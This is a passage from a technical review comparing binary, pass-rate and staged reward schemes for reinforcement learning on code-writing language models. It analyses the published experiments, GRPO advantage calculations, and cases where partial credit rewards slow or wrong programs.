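Suppose all four programs in a group fail. Two do not compile, one crashes and one gives wrong answers. A binary reward would give no signal. CodeRL's values have a mean of -0.725 and a standard deviation of about 0.295, which gives:

| Result | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | -1.0 | -0.93 | -0.37 |
| Compile error | -1.0 | -0.93 | -0.37 |
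| Runtime error | -0.6 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Wrong answer | -0.3 | 1.44 | 0.57 |

Although every reward is negative, GRPO makes the crashing program more likely and strongly reinforces the one with wrong answers. The program with wrong answers has an advantage of 1.44, not far below the 1.73 that the correct program A received earlier as the only success in a group of four. The answers don't need to be close to correct, since a program that prints 0 for every input also runs without error and receives -0.3.

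Larger groups can make the effect stronger. If 15 of 16 programs do not compile and the last one prints a wrong answer, the group has only two reward levels, and the wrong program's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. A lone correct program among 15 failures would get the same advantage. In such a group, it makes no difference that the reward for a wrong answer was set at -0.3 to keep it well below the +1 for a correct one.

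A correct program in the group usually reverses the sign. If one of the two programs with compile errors had passed every test instead, the advantages would be 1.63 for the correct program, -1.03 for the compile error, -0.50 for the crash and -0.10 for the wrong answer. In such a group, the error scores mainly penalize wrong answers less and code that doesn't compile more.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, treat positive advantages for failures as a flaw in GRPO when the rewards have several levels. In a batch from early in training, 18% of the rollouts were failures with a positive advantage. Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a fixed threshold for correctness:

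$$b=\max(R_{\text{min}},\mu)$$

With a threshold of 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the all-failing group would equal the rewards of -1, -1, -0.6 and -0.3. Training would make all four programs less likely, the invalid ones most of all.

Garg and colleagues tested blocking the reinforcement of failures on models that judge which of two solutions is correct, so it may work differently for models that write programs. After training on coding problems, their models were slightly less accurate on coding than models trained with ordinary GRPO (65.5% against 67.1% on average) but slightly more accurate on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%).

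### A 2026 ladder and its pilot

Sijwali and Saha's own reward gives more credit for each stage that a program reaches:

| Stage reached | Score |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without a runtime error | 0.4 |
| Prints any output | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6+0.4\,k/T$ |

They had seen many programs that computed a value but never printed it. Such a program fails every test, yet adding one print statement might fix it. Their scale distinguishes it from a program with a syntax error, which neither a binary nor a pass-rate reward can do.

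The drawback is that a program can earn 60% of the score without giving any correct answers. With ten tests, each test passed adds 0.04, so printing any output adds as much as passing five tests. Program D would score 0.68 and program B 0.92.

Sijwali and Saha used PPO to train DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct, a small open model. The reward combined the score above, weighted 0.6, with a score from a tool that looks for insecure code, weighted 0.4. They tested each version of the model on 20 held-out problems. The model wrote syntactically valid programs for 45% of the problems after supervised training and 60% after the best PPO run. That run also produced the only program that passed any test. Two other PPO runs lowered the share of valid programs to 15% and 25%.

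The gain in valid syntax is therefore three problems, from 9 to 12. With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 26–66% and 39–78%, so chance could easily account for the difference. The best run also had more training than the others, because it continued from an earlier PPO run. The supervised model's reported average reward of 0.40 is puzzling too, because every program received the full security score, which contributes 0.4, and valid syntax on 45% of the problems should add at least 0.05.

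Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and list a comparison with a binary reward as future work. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show that the ladder caused the improvement in one run. Two other runs got worse, and they count equally as evidence.

### How much is valid code worth?

The case for error scores is better for models that often write invalid code. A program has to run before it can be correct, so the full-pass rate equals the share of valid programs multiplied by the share of those that are correct. Sijwali and Saha's measurements of three models before training allow a rough estimate of what perfect syntax could add. The last column assumes that the repaired programs would be correct as often as the ones that were already valid:

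| Model | Valid syntax | Passes all tests | Estimate with perfect syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 20.2% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 48.9% | 7.6% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 83.4% | 14.3% | 17.1% |

Eliminating syntax errors could multiply the first model's success rate by five, but the third model's by only 1.2. Both estimates are probably too high, because a model is likely to make more syntax errors on the problems it is least able to solve.

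The extra training signal shrinks in the same way. In a group of 16 failures, error scores can separate valid from invalid programs only if the group contains both. Nearly every such group contains both if half of all failures are invalid, but only about 15% do if 1% of failures are invalid, by the formula for zero-signal groups. In most of those mixed groups, GRPO gives the one invalid program a large negative advantage and the other 15 the same small positive advantage, so the model learns nothing about which wrong answer was closest to correct.

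The early systems used models at the weak end of this range. Shojaee and colleagues trained a smaller CodeT5 model to fill in the last 25 tokens of Python functions. They had no tests, so they rewarded completions for compiling and for being similar to the original code. Training raised the share of completions that compiled from 52% to 98%, but the share that exactly matched the original barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%.

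Training on test results also changed how programs failed. Le and colleagues found fewer compile errors but more runtime errors after training. Liu and colleagues found fewer errors overall and more programs that passed every test, but also more wrong answers, because some of the repaired programs ran but were still incorrect. The share of timeouts rose slightly for a similar reason.

Recent support comes from work on unfamiliar languages and libraries, where even a capable model may write invalid code. *Option-GRPO* (2026) trained a model to use 12 software development kits (collections of code for building on a particular platform) that it had not seen. Pass@1 was 34.2% with a binary reward and 61.4% with a reward that scored execution in layers and added terms for quality and consistency. A plain GRPO run with only the layered execution score reached 52.7%. Much of the gain may therefore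 come from the layered score, but the runs differed in more than the reward.

*Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which deals with programming languages that have little training data, gives a program that does not compile a small positive score, which shrinks as the number of compiler errors grows. The test score carries more weight, so that compiling cannot become the main goal. However, the number of errors is a crude measure of how close a program is to compiling, since one missing bracket can cause many error messages.

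A more direct comparison gives little support for partial credit for compiling once most code compiles. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair code that failed to compile. There were no tests, so another language model judged whether a repair did the same thing as the developer's. One reward gave 1 for a correct repair and 0.5 for code that compiled but was judged wrong. The other gave 1 for a correct repair and 0 for anything else. On 400 evaluation tasks, accuracy was 48.0% with partial credit and 47.5% without it, a difference of two tasks. With partial credit, 86.25% of repairs compiled, compared with 84.25% without it.

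Both runs continued from a model that had already trained with the middle level and whose repairs compiled about 88% of the time. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about the start of training, when that level should help most. In a third run that rewarded only compilation, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or declined slightly. A model can make code compile by deleting the faulty part, so rewarding compilation is risky unless a correct program scores clearly higher.

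### Timeouts and unfinished answers

Timeouts are harder to score because the program does not always cause them. Program C times out because of its own code, but a fast, correct program can also exceed the limit when too many jobs share a machine. Penalising every timeout therefore lowers the reward for some good programs at random, and under GRPO this also changes the advantages of all the other programs in the group.

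Liu and colleagues penalize the whole program for a timeout, because no single line is clearly responsible. They do the same when the length limit cuts a program off and leaves a syntax error. Li, Su and colleagues instead remove a rollout from the update if the compiler times out or runs out of memory, the environment fails to start, or the length limit cuts off the answer. When a model repeats itself endlessly, they keep only the last step and penalize it, so that the update does not penalize the sensible steps before it. In preliminary runs, disabling any one part of their system for handling such cases often made training collapse or become unstable.

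Their rule for timeouts suits compilation, where the delay often comes from the build system. For contest programs, the rule would exempt C from a penalty for being slow, so the model would have less incentive to find the faster method.

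## Does partial credit produce better models than pass/fail?

Three research teams have compared the two kinds of reward on ordinary contest problems by training the same model twice, once with the binary reward and once with the plain pass rate. All three measured pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of programming-contest problems. The pass-rate model did slightly worse in one study and slightly better in another. In the third and most extensive study, which covered three models, neither reward was consistently better.

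### Two comparisons with opposite results

The French company Mistral compared the two rewards while developing its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) describes a standard reward that gave 0.1 for an answer in the required format and another 0.9 if the program passed all of 20 randomly chosen tests, which were the same for every program in a group. The alternative made the reward proportional to the share of tests passed. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps and discarded every group whose rollouts all had the same reward.

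With the proportional reward, the trainer discarded only a third as much data, and training was faster. But the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and its answers grew longer more slowly during training. Mistral kept the binary reward. *Magistral* suggests that partial rewards may send a false signal about incorrect programs and may react to minor differences between implementations, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

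The slower growth in length may have contributed to the lower score. In a separate analysis of a 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral found that the average reward rose with the logarithm of the average answer length. Under a binary reward, a program that fails one of its 20 tests receives nothing for correctness, so training favours answers that include a search for rare cases. Under a proportional reward, the same program already receives 95% of the credit, and a longer search can add only the last 5%. This explanation is a conjecture, and longer answers could instead result from learning to solve harder problems.

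Both runs lasted 250 steps, but they probably used different numbers of rollouts. Suppose the trainer discarded 60% of the groups with the binary reward and 20% with the proportional one. Filling a batch would then take 2.5 batches' worth of rollouts with the binary reward and 1.25 with the proportional one, so the binary run would have generated twice as many rollouts by step 250. With that many rollouts, the proportional run could have trained for another 250 steps, which might have reduced or eliminated a 2% deficit at step 250.

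Two months after Mistral's report, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the opposite result in *Klear-Reasoner*. The team, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model's answers. They trained it on code for 100 steps, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The model scored 61.0 on version 5 of LiveCodeBench when its reward was the share of tests passed, and 59.2 when it received a positive reward for passing every test and a negative one otherwise. The starting model had scored about 53, so most of the improvement came with either reward.

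Su and colleagues also point out that the pass-rate run had higher and less variable rewards during training. Neither is good evidence that the model was better. A program's pass rate can never be lower than its binary reward, so the same programs would earn a higher average under the pass rate. The lower variance is partly a result of the reward scale, and dividing by each group's standard deviation removes differences in scale before the update. The LiveCodeBench scores are the fairer comparison because they count only programs that pass every test, for both models.

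The team adopted the pass rate for its final model. That model's training also used a second signal, with a weight of 0.1, which directly raises the probability of the correct answers in each batch. If the comparison runs included this signal, it gave the pass-rate model an extra push towards programs that pass every test.

### A longer comparison on three models

Li and colleagues designed their experiments specifically to compare the two rewards. They trained three models:

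- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from the answers of the larger DeepSeek-R1.
- Qwen3-4B, a smaller reasoning model.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning before its answers.

The training set combined 880 LiveCodeBench problems with 2,641 from LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 786,000 programs. Each problem came up about 14 times. The researchers used each batch for a single update and changed only the reward within each pair of runs. They then tested the models on 403 newer problems, with 16 programs per problem.

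| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Difference | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | +0.3 | 57.6% | 55.6% | -2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | -0.2 | 58.8% | 57.1% | -1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | -2.2 | 59.1% | 56.8% | -2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | -0.1 | 30.5% | 28.8% | -1.7 |

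In three of the four settings, the pass@1 scores are within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The exception is Qwen3-4B, where the pass-rate model scored lower, mostly because of a 3.0-point gap on LeetCode.

On the LiveCodeBench problems alone, the four differences are +0.3, +1.0, -1.2 and -1.3 points. Together with Mistral's -2 and Kuaishou's +1.8, they average -0.2. This average is only a rough check because the six comparisons use different models and editions of the benchmark, but it shows no sign of a consistent advantage for either reward.

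### Faster at first

The pass-rate reward sped up early training. With GRPO and the DeepSeek model, it was clearly ahead of the binary reward at first, but the lead shrank until the two runs finished almost level. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller.

Li and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every program in a group fails, dividing by it magnifies even small gaps in pass rate, which RLOO leaves small. Partial credit therefore has far more influence under GRPO when few programs pass every test, but this extra influence fades as more of them do.

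A faster start is useful to a team that can only do a short run, but the results don't suggest that the early lead came with an ability to solve problems out of reach for the binary reward. Li and colleagues counted a training problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the two runs had the same outcome on 97% of the 3,521 problems: both solved 2,650 and neither solved 774. Of the remaining 97, the model solved 52 only under one reward and 45 only under the other.

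The 97% figure alone is less informative than it looks, because two runs with the same reward might also agree on most of the set. Many problems are so easy that a model would solve them after almost any training, and others are far too hard for a model of this size. It is more useful to look at the problems that the binary run failed, where partial credit should help most. The pass-rate run solved only about 6% of them, and it failed on a similar number of problems that the binary run had solved.

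### Successes on fewer problems

The pass@16 results are less favourable to partial credit. The researchers sampled exactly 16 programs per problem, so pass@16 is the share of test problems with at least one program that passes every test. In every setting, it was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with the pass-rate reward than with the pass/fail reward, even where pass@1 was the same or slightly higher.

When two models have the same pass@1, the one with the lower pass@16 has its successes concentrated on fewer problems. In the first row of the table, the binary model solved 57.6% of the problems at least once and succeeded in about 70% of its attempts at those problems. The pass-rate model solved 55.6% at least once and succeeded in about 74% of its attempts at those. Supporters of partial credit would expect the pass-rate model to solve more problems than the binary model, since the main purpose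 of partial credit is to help with problems that the model rarely solves.

The evidence for this effect is only suggestive. In the same pair of models, the binary model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model didn't, and the pass-rate model solved 8 that the binary model didn't. If each of these 23 problems were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The effect has the same direction in all four settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the settings share their training and test problems, so the results aren't independent.

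### Starting with partial credit and then switching

If the pass rate helps early in training and the binary reward works better later, a run could switch from one to the other. Li and colleagues tried this with the DeepSeek model and GRPO, using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. Pass@1 was 40.6% and pass@16 was 57.8%, almost the same as with the binary reward throughout. Pass@16 was 2.2 points higher than with the pass rate throughout. Their other variant, which gave harder tests more weight, also did not consistently beat the binary reward.

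This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, in which training stalled without a pass-rate warm-up. But Sun and colleagues' model had no successes to reinforce at the start, whereas Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of their problems. Their binary run was learning without a warm-up, though partial credit could make that learning start faster.

Li and colleagues' training set did contain hundreds of problems that went unsolved under both rewards, and these look more like the Manufactoria problems. But the conditions for a breakthrough were much worse, because each problem received only about 220 attempts over the whole run, mixed with attempts at thousands of other problems that mostly needed different methods. In the Manufactoria experiment, each problem had received about 570 attempts by the time the success rate jumped, and a success on one problem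 helped with the others.

The two results are compatible if a warm-up helps mainly when the model almost never writes a program that passes every test and the problems are similar enough that learning to solve one helps the model solve others. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by running the two-stage schedule on a mixed set of contest problems that the model initially never solves.

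### Evidence from related experiments

Wang and colleagues found that their contest model did worse when rewarded with the plain pass rate than with a binary reward, and that the gap was clearest on the harder benchmarks. This agrees with Mistral's result and the Qwen3-4B row above, although Wang's model could make several attempts at each problem.

*CodeScaler* (2026) provides more indirect evidence. It studies reward models, which learn to score programs without running them. These models learn from pairs of programs, one labelled better than the other. The researchers trained one reward model on pairs in which the better program had to pass every test, and another on pairs in which it had to pass more than 70% of the tests. They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model.

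The strict version gave a higher average over four benchmarks, 38.56 against 37.94, and *CodeScaler* attributes this to errors that remain in programs with high pass rates. The scores on the individual benchmarks are less clear:

| Benchmark | Strict labels | Looser labels |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 |

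The strict version's lead comes from MBPP, a set of short, basic Python tasks. Without MBPP, the looser version would lead 26.9 to 26.1. On two of the three contest benchmarks, a reward model that had learned to accept some partial-pass programs produced the better code model. This weakens the case that any credit for partial-pass programs must harm training. It is only limited evidence about using the pass rate itself as the reward, because the reward model learned only which of two programs was better and was not given their exact pass rates.

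### Why the results might differ

Chance is the simplest explanation for the conflict between Mistral's and Kuaishou's results. Each reported a difference of about two points, apparently from one run per reward, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Two runs with the same reward can finish with different scores because the seed determines, among other things, the order of the problems and which answers the model samples.

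Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* how much work it takes to measure small effects reliably. They trained six small models on mathematics in a total of 1,668 runs. They expected gains about as small as the variation between seeds, so they wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance and compared methods using the same seeds. One method selects problems that the model should solve about half the time. With 60 seeds, they measured a gain of 0.8 points from this method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which a single pair of runs could easily have missed or shown as a loss.

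They also found that ordinary GRPO came within half a point of this method when its initial learning rate was doubled. This matters for the code comparisons because a reward can appear better when the training settings happen to suit it. Li and colleagues used the same settings for every reward, which isolates the effect of the reward under those settings but leaves open whether the pass rate would do better under others.

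Comparing runs after the same number of updates can also mislead. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that scores each part of a mathematical solution by generating several continuations from it. These continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated. The method led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points when both had generated the same number of tokens.

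The pass rate does not need this extra compute, since it uses the same rollouts as the binary reward and only requires the trainer to finish running the tests. If the trainer discards groups without a signal, as Mistral's did, the binary reward uses more compute than the pass rate. A comparison at equal compute would therefore favour partial credit more than Mistral's did. Li and colleagues generated the same number of rollouts per step with both rewards, so their comparison needs no correction for generation compute.

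Kuaishou's positive result could be due to short training. Li and colleagues trained long enough for an early lead to fade, but Su and colleagues at Kuaishou stopped after 100 steps. Su and colleagues' final recipe uses 128 problems per batch with eight answers to each, or 1,024 programs per step, the same as in Li and colleagues' runs. If the comparison used those settings, it covered only about an eighth as many programs as one of Li and colleagues' runs. The 1.8-point gain may therefore be the same early lead, measured before it faded. However, Mistral's model was already behind after 250 steps, so training time cannot be the whole explanation.

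The algorithms also differed. Kuaishou's method divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives differences between failing programs a large influence. Mistral subtracted the group's mean and then rescaled the advantages over a larger set of rollouts, so small differences in pass rate stayed small compared with those between full-pass programs and failures. By the reasoning Li and colleagues apply to RLOO, this would weaken any early benefit from partial credit. Mistral found no significant difference between several ways of rescaling advantages, but it did not compare rewards in that test.

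Another possible cause is the limit on answer length. If the binary reward helps by encouraging longer reasoning, the benefit should be smaller when a model already reasons at length and the limit leaves little room for more. Kuaishou's comparison started from such a model and capped answers at 16,000 tokens, half the limit in the final training run. Training with each reward at several length limits could test this.

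Li and colleagues' results do not show that partial credit helps weak starting models most, although these models might seem the most likely to benefit because they produce fewer full-pass programs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with by far the lowest scores of their three models, and its pass@1 was practically the same with both rewards. But it still solved more than a fifth of the test problems per attempt after training, so it was never close to the extreme case in the Manufactoria experiment.

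Finally, the quality of the tests may matter. If one test in 20 is faulty and rejects a correct program, the binary reward falls from 1 to 0, while the pass rate falls only to 0.95. Su and colleagues noticed that some tests in public collections reject correct programs. They kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved often enough, but this filter can miss faulty tests. Mistral ran known solutions on its tests, discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much, and corrected some of the expected outputs. Li and colleagues' LeetCode tests had been checked against reference solutions.

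*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Its stepwise form of partial credit beat a binary reward with several sets of tests, and manual inspection of one set found that about 10% of the tests were invalid. This shows that some form of partial credit can help when tests are imperfect, but the stepwise reward differs from the plain pass rate, which may not help.

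### What published training recipes use

Developers have not settled on one scheme, although Li and colleagues describe the binary reward as the usual choice. A published recipe is evidence for its reward only if the developers compared that reward with an alternative, and many did not. PRIME, for example, mainly studied a way of scoring intermediate steps, not the pass rate. CURE (2025), which trains one model to write both programs and tests, based its rewards on pass rates but did not study their effect separately. Xiaomi gave harder tests more weight when training its 2025 model MiMo, but according to Li and colleagues, it evaluated this only briefly, as part of a larger recipe.

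| Recipe | Reward for code | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Binary, with a small reward for format | Compared with the pass rate, which scored 2% lower |
| Su and colleagues | Pass rate | Compared with a binary reward, which scored 1.8 points lower |
| Ficek and colleagues | Binary | Chosen as part of the recipe |
| PRIME | Pass rate | Chosen as part of the recipe |
| CURE | Based on pass rates | Chosen as part of the recipe |
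| MiMo | Tests weighted by difficulty | Briefly evaluated within a larger recipe |

Some recipes combine partial credit with pass/fail. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model that changes an existing project earns partial credit for the new requirements it meets, but it earns nothing if it breaks any test that passed before.

Strong results don't validate a reward, as the contest models of Ficek and colleagues illustrate. Supervised training raised the score of their smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points on the 2025 IOI. Reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems with a binary reward then raised it to 48.5%. Even if a different reward had doubled the gain from reinforcement learning, supervised training would still have accounted for most of the improvement.

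Their larger general model scored 502 of 600 points on the 2025 IOI after several rounds of feedback and revision, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The model had no reinforcement learning specific to code, so its score is not evidence for using a binary reward on contest problems.

Ficek and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards, combined with very long rollouts, may be one reason for the modest gain from reinforcement learning. Their experiments varied the supervised training before reinforcement learning but did not change the reward, so they do not show whether partial credit would have helped.

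The recipe may still have included some partial credit. The researchers kept all subtasks of a problem together when they split the data into training and validation sets, which implies that subtasks could appear as separate training problems. If so, a correct but slow program could earn credit for solving an easier version of a problem, as in the IOI, even though the reward for each training problem was binary.

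## Why can a higher pass rate lead away from a correct program?

Li and colleagues also examined their training runs to find out why a denser reward had not produced better models. The extra signal might have been smaller than it seemed, or it might have pushed the model in unhelpful directions.

### The signal was dense

The tests for a problem often overlap. If most programs passed all of them or none, the pass rate would behave almost like a binary reward, and we would expect the two to give similar results. Li and colleagues checked this in the pass-rate run of their DeepSeek model, leaving out the groups whose rewards were all equal. Of the remaining groups, 22.5% had two distinct rewards and 77.5% had three or more. In these groups, 47.2% of the programs passed some tests but not all, and so received a reward that the binary rule cannot give.

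### A test with one small update

The researchers used these rewards to give the model one small update at a time and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. They used a copy of the model saved early in the pass-rate run, and only problems for which no program in the group passed every test, since these are the groups partial credit is meant to help with. For each problem, they asked the larger DeepSeek-R1 for solutions and kept the problem only if one passed every test. This left 392 problems, each with a correct reference program that the smaller model never saw in training.

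The update is the one that GRPO would make for that group, and the result is the change in the log-probability of the reference program $y^*$:

$$\Delta=\log\pi_{\theta'}(y^*\mid x)-\log\pi_{\theta}(y^*\mid x),\qquad \theta'=\theta+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_ig_i$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the reference program before the update, and $\pi_{\theta'}(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability after it. A positive $\Delta$ means the update made the reference program more likely.

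| Reward | Group | Change in the reference program's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | As sampled, no full-pass program | Clustered tightly around zero |
| Pass rate | With a correct program added | Clearly more positive |
| Binary | As sampled, no full-pass program | Exactly zero |
| Binary | With a correct program added | Clearly more positive |

The binary result is exactly zero because a group in which every program fails is a zero-signal group. The training used no other term that could change the model, such as a penalty for drifting from the original, so $\theta'$ equals $\theta$.

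When a group contains no full-pass program, the binary reward produces no update. The pass rate does change the model, but on average it hardly moves it towards the reference. This would explain why partial credit failed to help. It is a weaker explanation for harm, because an update that makes almost no progress on average is no worse in that respect than no update. Any harm would have to come from side effects of the update, or from groups that do contain a full-pass program.

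### Why the pushes cancel

For a small step, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\approx\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,(g_i\cdot g^*)$$

where $g^*$ is the gradient of the reference program's log-probability. The product $g_i\cdot g^*$ measures how much making rollout $i$ more likely also makes the reference more likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the sum is positive only if the programs with higher pass rates tend to have larger products. A sum near zero means that moving towards the high-scoring programs brought the model hardly any closer to the reference than moving towards the low-scoring ones would have.

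For 20 randomly chosen problems, Li and colleagues also made a separate update for each of the 16 programs in the group. In many groups, some of these updates made the reference more likely and others made it less likely. They conclude that the opposing effects cancel when the algorithm adds them up.

However, opposing effects would appear even if the reward ranked all the programs correctly. Every group with a signal contains some programs with negative advantages, and training makes these less likely. Programs for the same problem have much in common, so this would often make the reference slightly less likely too. It is more telling that the positive effects were not clearly larger than the negative ones.

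### A brute-force program that passes 84% of its tests

LeetCode's *Construct Product Matrix*, one of the problems in the study, shows how rewarding a high pass rate can favor the wrong approach. The input is a grid of whole numbers. For each cell, the program must multiply the numbers in all the other cells and return the remainder after dividing the product by 12,345. For a grid containing 1, 2, 3 and 4, the answers are 24, 12, 8 and 6.

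The obvious method is to multiply all the cells together, then divide the product by each cell. The program has to keep the exact product, because taking the remainder early can lose information needed for the division. If the cells are 12,345, 2 and 1, the product leaves a remainder of 0, and dividing 0 can't give the correct first answer, 2.

One of the model's programs used exact division, which is fast and correct on a small grid. But a grid can have 100,000 cells with values of up to a billion, so their product can have about 900,000 digits, and the program must divide it 100,000 times. The program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

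Doocs' *2906. Construct Product Matrix*, a page of worked solutions, describes the efficient method, which avoids division by going through the grid twice. One pass computes the product of everything after each cell, and the other computes the product of everything before it, taking remainders along the way. Multiplying the two products gives the answer for that cell. For the grid of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the products after each cell are 24, 12, 4 and 1, and the products before it are 1, 1, 2 and 6. The running time is proportional to the number of cells.

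Another program in the same group had a logical error and passed fewer tests, but Li and colleagues judged it more useful for finding the correct solution. The pass-rate reward made the brute-force program more likely and the one with the logical error less likely. Like program C in the largest-sum example, the brute-force program is right but too slow.

### How often does this happen?

To count such cases, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program for the 392 problems with the reference and say why it failed. They then grouped the reasons. A fixable program is close to the reference and probably needs only a small repair. An unpromising one uses a different core algorithm, relies on a rule of thumb that happens to satisfy many tests, or is too slow. (Li and colleagues call the two kinds "helpful" and "harmful".)

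Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best unpromising program had a higher pass rate than the best fixable one. The researchers call this a reversal. They also found conflicts in 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), meaning that at least one unpromising program had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one.

In the 63.5% of groups that had both kinds of program and no reversal, the best fixable program had at least as high a pass rate as the best unpromising one. If pass rates were unrelated to the labels and each group had equal numbers of both kinds, about half the groups would have reversals, ignoring ties. The pass rate is therefore probably somewhat informative about which programs are worth reinforcing, but it is often wrong.

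The conflict figure sounds worse than it is, because a group contains a conflict if even one program of each kind is misplaced. Suppose a group has eight fixable and eight unpromising programs, and a fairly good reward gives each one an advantage with the right sign 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among eight programs is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. The chance of an error in both halves is the square of that, so 69% of such groups would contain a conflict. The figure does not show whether the misplaced programs outweigh the others.

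Both figures also depend on the labels. In the original analysis, the judge could see each program's pass rate, which may have influenced its decision. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other instructions and with a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Judge | Instructions | Problems with both kinds | Reversals | Conflicts among all 392 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | 318 | 116 (36.5%) | 225 (57%) |
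| DeepSeek-R1 | Pass rate hidden | 270 | 101 (37.4%) | 164 (42%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Strong evidence needed for "harmful" | 211 | 68 (32.2%) | 85 (22%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Stricter about near misses | 251 | 92 (36.7%) | 152 (39%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 212 | 61 (28.8%) | 90 (23%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Pass rate hidden | 215 | 74 (34.4%) | 104 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Strong evidence needed for "harmful" | 200 | 72 (36.0%) | 84 (21%) |
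| GPT-5.4 | Stricter about near misses | 195 | 73 (37.4%) | 93 (24%) |

The reversal rate is fairly stable, at 29–37% of the groups with both kinds, but the conflict rate varies more. The original combination of judge and instructions gave the highest conflict rate of the eight, and every GPT-5.4 figure is less than half as high. A conflict rate of 20–40% is therefore a safer summary than 57%. The two judges broadly agree on reversals, but both are language models, and an experienced programmer might sort the programs differently.

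### How GRPO magnifies small differences

GRPO can give these ranking errors as much influence as a real success. Suppose four programs have pass rates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The best program is only 0.075 above the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.043 raises its advantage to 1.73, as much as a lone full-pass program gets among three that fail every test:

| Rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
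|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | -0.58, -0.58, -0.58, 1.73 | -0.03, -0.03, -0.03, 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | -0.58, -0.58, -0.58, 1.73 | -0.33, -0.33, -0.33, 1.00 |

If the suite has ten tests, pass rates of 0.1 and 0.2 differ by one test. Under RLOO, the program that passes one more test gets a tenth of the advantage of the program that passes all ten.

In a batch with 60 groups like the first row and four like the second, GRPO gives all 64 groups the same advantages. The four groups with a correct program therefore account for only 6% of the total squared advantage, a rough measure of their influence on the update. Under RLOO, they account for 87%.

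The division has a different effect with a binary reward. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in large groups GRPO multiplies the value of a small improvement in $p$ by

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This weight is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that it is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. With a binary reward, GRPO therefore maximises the average of that function over the problems, whereas without the division it would maximise the average success rate. The extra weight at low $p$ then reinforces programs that have passed every test. With a pass-rate reward, the division also magnifies differences between programs that are all wrong.

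Whether this magnification helps depends on how reliable the differences are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as the true quality of an answer plus random noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same total weight, so when answers are about equally good, noise mostly determines the update. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions, using another model's scores as the reward. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing tasks. Removing it made little difference in mathematics with a binary reward.

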